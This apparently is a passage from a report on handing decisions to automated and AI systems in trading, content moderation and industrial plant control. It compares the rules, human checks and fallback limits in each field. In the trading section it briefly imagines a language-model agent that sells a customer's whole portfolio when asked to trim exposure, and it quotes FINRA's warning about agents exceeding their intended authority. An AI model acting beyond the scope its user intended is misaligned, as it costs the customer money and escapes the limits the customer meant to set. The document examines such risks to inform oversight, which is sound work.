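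The EU's main rules for trading algorithms, a regulation known as RTS 6, have applied since January 2018, and the UK kept them after leaving the EU. They also require checks on price and size before an order goes out, but they cover much more of an algorithm's life:

- **Testing.** A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market, including under stressed conditions, and confirm that it works properly with each exchange's systems. It must then release the algorithm gradually, within limits set beforehand.
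- **Changes.** Before a material change goes live, someone designated by senior management must review it.
- **Kill function.** The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange.
- **Self-assessment.** Every year the firm must check its own compliance and produce a validation report.

RTS 6 also requires a limit on how many times an algorithm can repeat itself. After a set number of executions, the system must switch off until a designated staff member turns it back on. A limit like this could have stopped Power Peg before anyone at Knight understood the fault.

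The kill function cannot undo trades. If Knight's unwanted positions built up at the average rate, it held about $1.5 billion of them ten minutes into its failure, and canceling the remaining orders then would have left it with all of them. Stopping is therefore a safe fallback for a trading firm only if the firm can afford the positions it holds at that moment. This is a good reason to put most of the effort into limits that act before a trade.

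Both sets of rules cover changes that add no new function. If a broker raises a customer's threshold from $10 million to $100 million, the same algorithm can operate within a limit ten times larger. Under the US rule, the broker has to make that change itself. RTS 6 may also require a review, depending on whether the firm considers the change material.

### How well firms comply

The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) covered ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten. Many ran these controls on an internal server that stopped any order in breach of a limit from leaving the firm's gateway, an arrangement Knight lacked.

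Firms were weaker in the work that supports the controls. Some had out-of-date policies or had not clearly written down what counted as a material change. Some gave their boards no information about new algorithms. Some self-assessments left out whole parts of RTS 6, such as outsourced IT, and at some firms the compliance staff did not know enough about the algorithms to challenge the traders. Firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the supplier's simulations, and some did not understand well how the supplier had developed them.

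Some of the better firms' practices would be useful outside finance. When they moved an established algorithm to a new market, many reviewed it as thoroughly as a new one, even if it had run elsewhere for years. Some checked past changes for any that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial. Others began live operation with small pilot trades and examined each one closely.

The FCA asked two firms for formal attestations that improvements would follow, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request. The overall result is encouraging, but the sample was only ten firms, and the FCA relied on documents, data and meetings without setting off a fault to see what would happen. Knight's own reviewers had also relied on a list of controls when they concluded that the firm complied.

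### Agents that take instructions in plain language

A conventional trading algorithm uses rules or a statistical model built for a particular market, while an agent based on a language model can start from an instruction in ordinary language. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) gives the example of telling an agent to reduce exposure if volatility rises dramatically. The agent must decide what counts as dramatic, which holdings to sell and how much of each.

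Suppose a customer with $20,000 in shares gives that instruction, meaning to sell about $2,000 worth, but the agent sells everything. Each order has a normal price and size, none duplicates another, and the total is far below the broker's threshold. The checks in Rule 15c3-5 screen for abnormal orders, so they would let all of these through even though the agent misunderstood the instruction.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokers. Its chief regulatory operations officer, Ruppert, warns in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents may act beyond a user's "actual or intended scope and authority". Software can block an agent that exceeds its actual authority if someone has written down the limits, but an agent may exceed what the user intended without breaking any written limit.

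Ruppert also lists six types of agent that brokers are beginning to explore, from ones that answer customers to ones that look for fraud. The list includes trade execution agents, which analyze the market, generate a strategy and carry out the trades, with varying amounts of human oversight. A single product could then analyze, decide and execute, steps that markets took over several decades. The list comes from conversations with firms and doesn't include how many firms use each type. It creates no new rules, because FINRA considers its existing rules to apply to any technology.

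### Limits that the customer sets

Some retail customers can already use such agents. On June 11, 2026, the crypto exchange Coinbase launched a service that lets assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT trade and make payments. SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026) describes it as a separate account built for agents. The agent can start trading once the user connects an existing Coinbase account and sets spending limits. According to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Lets Users Connect AI Agents to Trading Accounts*, the service allowed trading in both cryptocurrencies and crypto derivatives from the first day.

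CoinMarketCap's *Coinbase Lets AI Agents Trade and Pay for Users* reports that users can also cap the size of each trade and restrict which services the agent may use. Coinbase compared this to giving someone a budget card instead of access to a bank account. The comparison is accurate if the user gives the agent its own isolated portfolio, but Coverager's *Coinbase launches Coinbase for Agents* notes that the agent can use the main account instead.

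Coinbase's software can enforce these settings, but the customer who chooses them may never have set such limits before, and it's easy to leave something out. Suppose a user caps each trade at $200 but doesn't limit how often the agent trades. If each trade costs 0.5% in fees, buying and selling the same $200 of bitcoin 100 times costs $200, even if the price never moves and every trade is within the cap.

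The News International lists other limits that are becoming common for trading agents. Platforms can block withdrawals and trades with borrowed money, and can require approval before the agent sells long-term holdings. The approval requirement is especially sensible because it interrupts the user only for rare and important decisions. But customers can often loosen these settings when they feel optimistic. Under the US market access rule, by contrast, someone other than the customer controls the thresholds. That rule covers securities, so it does not apply to trading in bitcoin.

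Coinbase also has a more cautious product, Advisor, which entered testing in the same month. It can suggest trades but needs the user's approval before executing them, according to Value the Markets' *Coinbase Launches AI Investment Advisor Under SEC Oversight*. CoinMarketCap reports that Coinbase describes Advisor as registered with the SEC and with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets. A Coinbase customer can therefore choose between a registered adviser that recommends trades and an outside assistant that acts within limits the customer has set, and no one has to review that choice.

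Competitors are moving in the same direction. The crypto exchanges Gemini and OKX have opened their platforms to AI-controlled accounts, and the German broker Scalable Capital lets major AI assistants analyze portfolios and start trades.

### What regulators are considering

The CFTC held a public forum on AI and agentic finance on October 28, 2026. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) reported beforehand that the agenda included a session on how existing rules might apply when agents trade for people, but no proposals for new rules.

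EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) describes CFTC chairman Michael Selig's example of a household appliance that earns rewards on cryptocurrency and spends them on groceries. Current rules assume that regulators can identify each market participant and its role. If the appliance makes an illegal trade, it is unclear who should be held responsible, whether its developer should have registered, and how a regulator would find the customer behind it. Selig also said that agents could give small traders the kind of risk management that only institutions have now.

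CFTC chair Selig promised a "grounded" approach to overseeing agentic finance and asked the industry for feedback, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that he has indicated the agency may write rules for AI in trading and financial advice.

Central banks worry more about many agents acting at once. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in her June speech *Agents of change* that agents which respond to the same events in similar ways could make market swings worse. Limits on individual firms don't prevent this. Agents at 200 firms, each with a $50 million limit, could together sell $10 billion of the same bond without any firm breaking its limit.

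The Bank, Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulated markets to find out which features of an agent's design cause this kind of herding. Breeden said the work could also explore whether markets need something like a kill switch that limits or stops trading everywhere when faulty AI models cause a meltdown. US stock exchanges already have a blunt version, which pauses trading when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. But the pause starts only after prices have fallen, when the agents have already done much of their selling.

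Breeden also said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent "is unlikely to be realistic", and that finance may need more sophisticated forms of governance. Knight's 4 million executions support her first point, and they came from an ordinary router rather than an agent. A person could still approve an agent's strategy, its limits or an unusually large trade.

### How close is agentic trading?

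Breeden said that, for now, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. She based this on an industry standards body's review of how practitioners say they use AI, and added that their use could change quickly. Consumers had so far mainly used agents to recommend purchases and still made the payments themselves.

Many professional traders expect the change to be slow. St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, a November article in the trade publication Risk.net, that they cited the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Relationships matter more in some markets than in others. A trader selling a large block of a rarely traded bond may have to call potential buyers, while buying 100 Apple shares requires no relationship.

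People in the crypto business expect something very different. *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) reports that Alex Svanevik, who runs the analytics company Nansen, told Fortune that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028. Both predictions come from people with something at stake, since the traders want to keep their jobs and Svanevik's company sells data to the kind of customer who would use an agent.

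They are also talking about different markets. Crypto exchanges run around the clock and have software interfaces that an agent can use easily, and a customer can try out an agent with $500. An asset manager would have to trust an agent with its clients' savings, in orders big enough to move the price. It makes sense for agents to arrive first where customers can choose to risk a small loss, and the slower pace among institutions gives regulators some time. But an asset manager could give an agent considerable authority without building a new trading system. Its execution algorithms already place orders without anyone approving each one, so it would only have to let the agent's research output feed into them.

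## Content moderation: from flagging posts to removing them

Content moderation is the work of finding posts that break the law or a platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. Social media platforms usually publish a post first and examine it afterwards. At first, software helped people find these posts. On the largest platforms, it now also makes many of the decisions and can remove a post without a person reviewing it.

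### From known images to suspended accounts

PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, finds copies of images that people have already identified as showing child sexual abuse. It reduces each image to a set of numbers, a digital fingerprint, that stays nearly the same if someone resizes or slightly alters the picture. A platform compares the fingerprint of each uploaded image with a list of known ones. A match is strong evidence because a person has already judged the original, so a platform can block the image automatically with little risk. The main weakness is the list, which doesn't include new images and can contain wrong entries that cause the same mistake on every platform that uses it.

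Classifiers can deal with new material. They learn from posts that people have labelled, and score each new post on how likely it is to break a rule. Platforms can use the scores to choose which posts human reviewers see, and to put the worst or most widely seen posts first. Ranking matters more when reviewers can't keep up. If software flags 300,000 posts a day and reviewers can examine 100,000, the ranking determines which 200,000 stay up unchecked.

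The platform can also use the score to act on the post automatically, either by showing it to fewer people or by removing it. Suspending the account goes further, because it affects everything the person has posted and prevents them from posting more. Platforms often suspend people after several violations, which is a problem if the classifier's errors are related. A classifier that mistakes one breastfeeding photo for nudity will probably make the same mistake with the next, so a midwife could lose her account because of a single flaw in the software.

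### Why quiet demotion is an action

Moving a post down a feed can remove most of its audience, even though it looks like the sorting the feed already does. For example, a bakery's post might normally reach 10,000 people. If a classifier suspects a scam and the platform lowers the post's ranking, it might reach only 500, a loss of 95%. The baker can still see the post on the bakery's page, so they may conclude that nobody was interested and see no reason to appeal.

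The system may use the same score to rank the reviewers' queue, but the post keeps its audience until a reviewer decides. Connecting the score to the feed therefore expands what the system can do, just as connecting the freight yard's detector to the gate does.

Ordinary ranking can be hard to tell apart from demotion, which users often call shadow banning. EU law distinguishes them by the platform's reason for ranking a post low. A platform generally has to tell the author if it demotes a post because the post is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, but not if it ranks the post low because few people are likely to click on it.

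### Why a good detector can be unfit to remove posts

Suppose people publish 1 billion posts, of which 0.1%, or 1 million, break the rules. A classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999 million. It therefore flags 950,000 posts correctly and 9.99 million wrongly, so under 9% of its flags are correct. The wrong flags outnumber the correct ones because posts that follow the rules are so much more common.

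This classifier is still useful for ordering the review queue. Reviewers who picked posts at random would find one violation in 1,000, but among the flagged posts they find about one in 12. If the platform let it remove posts, the classifier would take down more than ten harmless posts for every harmful one.

The platform can reduce these errors by raising the threshold, the score above which the software acts. The first row below shows the classifier just described, and the other two what might happen at higher thresholds.

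| Threshold | Harmful posts caught | Harmful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 950,000 | 50,000 | 9,990,000 | 8.7% |
| Medium | 800,000 | 200,000 | 999,000 | 44% |
| High | 500,000 | 500,000 | 49,950 | 91% |

At the high threshold, the platform makes 200 times fewer wrongful removals than at the low one, but it misses ten times as many harmful posts. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful posts that are caught. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is of little use here because a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the low-threshold classifier.

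A platform can set a different threshold for each action, sending posts to reviewers at a low score and removing them automatically only at a high one. In this example, demoting posts at the medium threshold would cut the audience of nearly a million harmless posts. Few of the people who posted them would notice and complain, so the platform would learn little about its mistakes. It may still be tempted to demote posts at that threshold because demotion seems milder than removal.

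The best threshold also depends on the harm. Many people would accept some wrongful removals to keep child abuse images offline, but not to keep out mild insults.

### YouTube removes the reviewers, 2020

YouTube's software normally sent suspicious videos to human reviewers, who cleared millions of them every quarter, according to the company's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*. When the pandemic kept reviewers at home in the spring of 2020, YouTube could either remove only what the remaining staff had time to check or let the software remove more videos by itself. It chose the second, knowing that this would take down some videos that broke no rules.

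YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives a figure of 5.6 million for the previous quarter, while Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives 6.1 million. Removals for suspected violent extremism or danger to children more than tripled because YouTube accepted lower accuracy in those areas.

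Appeals against YouTube video removals rose from 166,000 to more than 325,000, and reinstatements rose from about 41,000 to more than 160,000, according to *Youtube videos moderators filters human appeals*, a copy of a report by The Verge. Some of the reinstated videos may have been appealed in an earlier quarter.

YouTube reinstated 25% of the appealed videos in the first quarter and 50% in the second, which is good evidence that the automatic removals were less accurate. The rise in appeals is weaker evidence, because removals also roughly doubled and people appealed against nearly the same share of them as before, a little under 3%.

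It doesn't show how much less accurate the removals were. The reinstated videos made up only about 1.4% of all removals, but most people never appealed. If the removals they didn't appeal were wrong as often as the appealed ones, half of all removals were wrong. The true share was probably well below that, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

YouTube limited the damage by adding staff to handle appeals and by generally not issuing strikes for videos that no person had reviewed. Strikes are penalties that can lead to the loss of a channel, so withholding them made a wrongful removal less likely to result in a wrongful suspension.

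Facebook and Instagram users had much less chance of getting a removal corrected in spring 2020. The company notified them that it might not consider their appeals. EFF found that Instagram removed more than 380,000 posts for alleged terrorist content in the second quarter of 2020 and recorded no appeals, compared with about 8,100 appeals the quarter before. With no appeals recorded, a count of successful appeals could not reveal any of the software's mistakes.

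### Meta narrows automatic enforcement, 2025

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved in the other direction in January 2025 by limiting automatic removal. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that automatic filters would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, and that the company would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. Even within that narrower range, the filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content", as Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes him.

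Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* says the result was half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States, with little change in the amount of violating content that people saw in most problem areas. But a platform that removes less content will make fewer wrongful removals, even if its judgment is no better. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter, and that its removals for hateful content were the lowest since 2018. The drop in mistakes may therefore be due more to removing less content than to better detection.

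Soon afterwards, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* acknowledged that the company's changes to reduce mistakes had led to people seeing more violent and graphic content on Facebook. Meta then took further measures to reduce the amount people saw.

The new policy left automatic enforcement in place for the most serious accusations, where a mistake hurts the user most. In July 2025 the BBC reported that Meta had told three people it was permanently disabling their Instagram accounts over alleged child sexual exploitation. Meta restored the accounts only after the press raised the cases. By then more than 27,000 people had signed a petition that accused Meta's AI moderation of banning people wrongly and called its appeals process inadequate. The petition can't show how common the mistakes were, or whether software made them.

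### AI takes over the reviewers' work, 2026

Large language models have since given platforms a way to automate human review as well as detection. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years, deploying each after it had consistently outperformed current methods. Meta would use fewer outside contractors, but people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

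Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced half of Meta's requests for human review. Meta planned to raise that share to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026.

Replacing a human reviewer with a language model weakens the human check without giving the system any new power over posts. The workflow may look the same, with one program flagging a post and a reviewer deciding what to do about it, but no person reviews the post.

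In Meta's latest tests, its language models made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. If those results hold in everyday use, the case for the change is strong, particularly since the systems cover far more than the roughly 80 languages Meta covered before. Reviewers also have to look at fewer disturbing images. But 13% is an average, so a system could still make more mistakes than reviewers in Turkish or with satire. And if the figure describes mistakes per decision, a system that makes twice as many decisions as reviewers did would make 74% more mistakes in total.

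Meta employees gave The Guardian a much worse account in November 2026. They said that layoffs had halved some teams and that the software struggled with nuance, especially outside English (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Users also found it harder to get mistakes corrected. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The group counted only the cases it learned of, so some of the increase may come from more people reporting them. Meta denies any political bias.

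The employees' account and Meta's test results could both be right, because the tests compare decisions, while much of the employees' complaint is about what happens after a wrong decision.

Reducing the number of human reviewers also creates a longer-term problem. Meta's models learn from reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. With fewer reviewers, Meta will have fewer new decisions to train them on when slang changes or a new kind of scam appears. YouTube said in 2020 that human review was necessary both to train its own software and to check it. Meta has also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, and test results for Gemini don't automatically apply to Muse Spark.

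TikTok relies heavily on automation too. In the second half of 2025, it classed 91% of the moderation decisions it submitted to an EU database as fully automated. In August 2025, the BBC reported that TikTok planned to cut hundreds of moderation jobs in Britain. YouTube's reliance on automation is harder to establish because the figures it published for that half-year contradict one another, though it reported 6,024 moderators whose work does not depend on language.

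### What the EU requires

Most of these figures exist because of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. The act mainly regulates what happens after a removal, and doesn't require a person to approve the removal.

A platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, must generally send the user a statement of reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists what the statement must contain, including the facts the platform relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automation and how the user can challenge the decision. Bulk commercial spam is exempt. The platform also sends a copy without personal data to a public database.

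Users can appeal to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. This rule is broader than Meta's promise to keep people involved in appeals against disabled accounts, because it also covers individual posts. The act doesn't set a minimum time for human review, though, and a hurried reviewer may simply confirm what the software recommends.

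Platforms must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these down by language and pay for an independent audit every year.

### What the published figures reveal

The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* recently recorded 3.8 billion statements of reasons over six months, with 43% of decisions fully automated. Online shops dominate the total, so neither number is much of a guide to social media. *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly · 2023*, an independent compilation of the data, reports that Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month.

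For social media, the best evidence comes from Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. They examined 630 million statements that the eight largest platforms submitted for the second half of 2025, and compared them with the platforms' own reports for the same period. The reports followed a common EU template for the first time and included these figures for automated moderation:

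| Platform | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user videos) | 86% | 0.15% |

Facebook's figures resemble those for the high threshold in the earlier example, with few wrong flags and about half the violations missed. This is roughly what one would expect after Zuckerberg's instruction to require more confidence. Facebook also reported 100% accuracy, which again shows how uninformative that measure is. Even with 96% precision, about 6.9 million actions would have been wrong if that rate applied to all 172 million that Facebook reported taking on its own initiative to enforce its terms.

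YouTube's recall would mean that its software finds three in every 2,000 violating videos. In 2020, software first detected 95% of the videos YouTube removed, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). The two measures differ, but YouTube probably calculated the recall figure in an unusual way. The act doesn't specify which posts a platform must test its software on or who decides the right answers, so even plausible figures may not be comparable between platforms.

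The disclosures about automation are no more reliable. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no statements in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, although it had acted on the posts almost instantly. YouTube reported about 30 million actions against user content under its own terms, but the database contains only 170,000 of them. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell from the data which version is right, or whether the platforms interpret the categories differently.

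Appeals partly check whether the decisions were correct. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also turn to independent dispute bodies, which overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that they closed in the first half of 2025. These reversals help users but, as with YouTube in 2020, they don't show how many of the unchallenged decisions were wrong. The database doesn't show this either, because it doesn't include the posts themselves.

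### What the auditors left out

An auditor can go further than the public because the platform must provide access to its data and premises. The first audits, published at the end of 2024, made little use of that access. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that the accounting firm EY gave no conclusion on many of Facebook's duties, including those to give reasons and provide an appeals system, because the Commission was already investigating them. In 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (SCL, *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025), so Meta may well have been breaching a duty on which EY gave no conclusion.

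Auditors also did little testing of their own. EY described inspecting "a submission" to check that Facebook confirms receipt of complaints about illegal content. Holznagel found no sign that auditors had submitted many complaints to see how a platform handled them. Several audit reports expressly gave no opinion on how the platforms' algorithms were designed or operated, so a favorable audit is not evidence that a classifier works well.

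The audits disclosed some of the platforms' internal standards. Facebook, for example, aims to decide appeals within 72 hours. Its first restriction on users who frequently post illegal content is a 24-hour block after seven violations in a year.

KPMG (2026), which itself audits TikTok, found that the share of positive audit opinions rose from 72% to 79% in the second round, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Better compliance may explain part of this, but the platforms choose and pay their auditors. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, had been unusually critical and had assessed duties that were under investigation. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X then hired a different firm instead of working to carry out FTI's recommendations.

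## Industrial control: from advising operators to moving the valves

Industrial plants had automatic controllers long before machine learning. Over the past decade, some have also let software trained on data choose settings that operators used to choose, and at a few the software now moves the valves itself. An overheated reaction cannot be undone the way a platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, so plants run the new software alongside older, simpler equipment that can overrule it.

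### The layers of a plant

Suppose a plant uses steam to keep a tank of solvent at 80°C. The lowest layer of the control system consists of a thermometer and a steam valve. Above them, a local controller, usually a small industrial computer, reads the thermometer every second or so and adjusts the valve to hold the temperature at its target, called the setpoint. The next layer, supervisory control, covers many such controllers. It shows operators the state of the process, raises alarms and lets them change the setpoints. Site-wide systems for planning maintenance and production sit above that, and the company's ordinary business network is at the top.

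The safety system is separate from all of these. If the solvent reaches 95°C, it shuts off the steam, whatever the other layers are commanding. Its only function is to bring the tank to a safe state.

An optimizer is software that looks for better settings, such as ones that use less steam. Suppose it calculates that 78°C would be enough. With open-loop advice, a form of recommendation mode, the optimizer displays the new setpoint and an operator decides whether to enter it. With closed-loop control, the optimizer enters the setpoint itself. Engineers also call the local controller's constant corrections a closed loop, so a tank under open-loop advice still has a closed loop in that sense. Moving to closed-loop control may require no new equipment, because the supervisory system already accepts setpoints from a keyboard and only has to accept them from a program too.

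### Google's cooling system

Data centers use a lot of electricity to run the chillers, pumps and cooling towers that remove heat from their servers. DeepMind (2016), an AI lab in the same corporate group as Google, described neural networks it had trained on past readings from thousands of sensors in Google's data centers. The system recommended settings, which operators checked and applied.

The operators learned some better practices from the software, such as spreading the cooling over more machines. But they reported that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether it could make the same savings on its own. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that the software now controlled the cooling directly in several data centers.

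Every five minutes, the software collects a snapshot of the sensor readings and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It sends the data center the combination predicted to use the least energy within a set of safety constraints, and the local control system checks it and carries it out. Entering all 288 combinations a day by hand would take up most of an operator's time.

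Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

1. The software estimates how confident it is in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
2. Two separate sets of constraints apply to each action before it takes effect (two-layer verification).
3. Continuous monitoring looks for any breach of the safety constraints.
4. The cloud software and the equipment on site stay in constant communication.
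5. If the AI breaches a constraint, the system automatically switches to a neutral state.
6. The switch is smooth, to avoid sudden changes to the cooling.
7. The conventional rules that ran the cooling before remain available as a backup.
8. A person can override the AI at any time.

Only the first two can stop a bad action before it reaches the equipment. The others detect trouble or help the site return to a fallback state.

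In two-layer verification, the cloud software first checks the AI's commands against a list of constraints defined by the data center's operators. The local control system on site then checks them against its own constraints. Suppose a repair requires the chilled water to stay above 8°C temporarily, and the staff update only the local system. The cloud software might still order 7°C, but the local system would reject the command. As an enforcement layer, the second check works even if the AI or its list is wrong. It would not catch a limit that was wrong in both lists, or a faulty sensor that both checks relied on.

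At launch, the directly controlled system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline. After nine months, the saving was around 30%. These savings apply only to cooling, not to the servers, which use far more electricity. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the growing amount of training data. But they compare the system with past performance, so changes in the weather or equipment could account for part of the improvement.

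Google weakened the human check but also narrowed the range of settings the AI could use, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. This was a sensible trade-off, though Google planned for it to be temporary. Gamble and Gao wrote that the boundaries would expand "as the technology matures", but they did not say what evidence would show that it had matured or who would decide.

### The same method in other people's buildings

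Google and DeepMind later worked with the equipment maker Trane to test a similar algorithm outside Google, on a university campus and in a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the trials. In reinforcement learning, software improves by trying actions and learning from the results.

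The AI and Trane's conventional controller ran the cooling on alternate days for three months. The researchers then compared hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept within the comfort limits about as often as the conventional controller. These savings are smaller than Google's 30%, but the comparison is much more convincing. The savings grew during this trial too, and Luo and colleagues suggest more data, software fixes and more favorable autumn weather as possible reasons.

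Writing down the limits was hard. The building managers could recognize a bad situation, but they had never had to list every such situation in advance. The team set 59 limits on the AI's actions and 24 on the results of those actions. Sometimes the limits on actions conflicted, leaving no permitted action. Some limits on results were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too.

The software could guarantee the limits on actions, because it could compare a command with the limit before sending it. A limit on results depends on a prediction. For each candidate action, several neural networks predicted the result, and the software took their average and added a margin that grew with their disagreement. It rejected the action if

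average prediction + α × spread > limit,

where α sets how cautious the software is. Suppose the water in a pipe must stay below 8°C and α is 2. If the networks predict 7.6°C on average with a spread of 0.3, the total is 8.2 and the software rejects the action. An action with a prediction of 7.7°C and a spread of 0.1 comes to 7.9 and passes, even though the predicted temperature is higher. This protects against uncertainty that the networks recognize, but they can also agree on a wrong answer.

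The software sometimes chose an action with uncertain energy use so it could learn from the result. It also retrained daily on the latest data, so a review of the trained model would have been out of date within a day. The written limits changed only when someone edited them, and the building's management system could alter an unsafe command before it reached the equipment. For a controller that keeps learning, reviewers can do more by examining these limits than by approving one version of the model.

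*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the trials as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data centers as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public primary source, because their controller may only have predicted the results of different actions and chosen the best one. Which method it used matters for the history of reinforcement learning, but the software had the same authority over the cooling either way.

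Other companies have been more cautious about learning on live equipment. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that Meta trained its cooling AI in a simulator because a system that learned while running a real data center could let temperatures become unsafe. Mistakes in a simulator do no harm, but the AI may learn to rely on something the simulator models incorrectly.

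### Two valves at a Japanese chemical plant

The Japanese control company Yokogawa gave its AI a more direct role at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi. The plant belonged to JSR until April 2022, when the business became ENEOS Materials. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid level in the column has to stay steady, or product quality suffers. Conventional automation could not keep it steady through disturbances such as changes in the weather, so operators adjusted two valves by hand.

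Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how an AI took control of a plant's valves in three steps. The AI first learned on a simulator of the plant. Operators then typed its proposed valve settings into the control system, which let the team compare its choices with what experienced staff knew. Finally, the AI controlled the valves itself for 35 days in January and February 2022.

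In terms of the solvent tank, the AI decided how far to open the steam valve instead of only proposing 78°C. It worked one layer below an optimizer that changes setpoints, because no local controller calculated the valve position. The existing control system still ran the rest of the process, and the plant kept its safety instruments. Staff could stop the AI and return to normal operation.

The AI resumed work after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year before the company formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it remained stable through seasonal temperature swings of about 40°C and used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control did. These figures come from the supplier and its customer, but almost a year of continuous operation is much stronger evidence than a short demonstration.

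Yokogawa's two accounts differ on whether the AI model changed after the shutdown. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. The later account says a new version of the model started in April 2022, after the shutdown. If that version was adapted to the modified plant, the year of operation is weaker evidence that an unchanged model can cope with such modifications.

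During the 35 days, operators phoned a member of the project team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They had the means to stop it but apparently weren't sure they had the authority. In an emergency, a call like that could use up the time available to act.

The fallback is for operators to adjust these two valves by hand again, because conventional automation had never managed them. That was easy in 2022, when operators had been doing it every day, but it will be harder after the AI has done it for several years. Google's fallback has less of this problem because its conventional rules can run the cooling automatically.

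The AI at Yokkaichi keeps the liquid within 5% of its target level, and staff would already like to reduce this to about 2%. They also hope to use it in the plant that turns butadiene into rubber. Tightening the band means doing the same task more precisely, but the rubber plant has different hazards. Polymerization, the reaction that makes the rubber, releases heat and can run out of control, so a good record on the distillation column would not be enough to justify using the AI there.

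### Gas, petrochemicals and water since 2025

Yokogawa has since moved from two valves to a much larger process. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that several coordinated AI agents now directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. The process cleans natural gas with amine, a chemical that absorbs corrosive and toxic gases. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, Yokogawa again trained the agents on a simulator, then connected them to the existing control system so its safety functions would still apply. The companies extended the AI's control in three phases. Cook's *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco’s Fadhili Gas Plant* (2025) reports reductions of 10–15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in electricity use.

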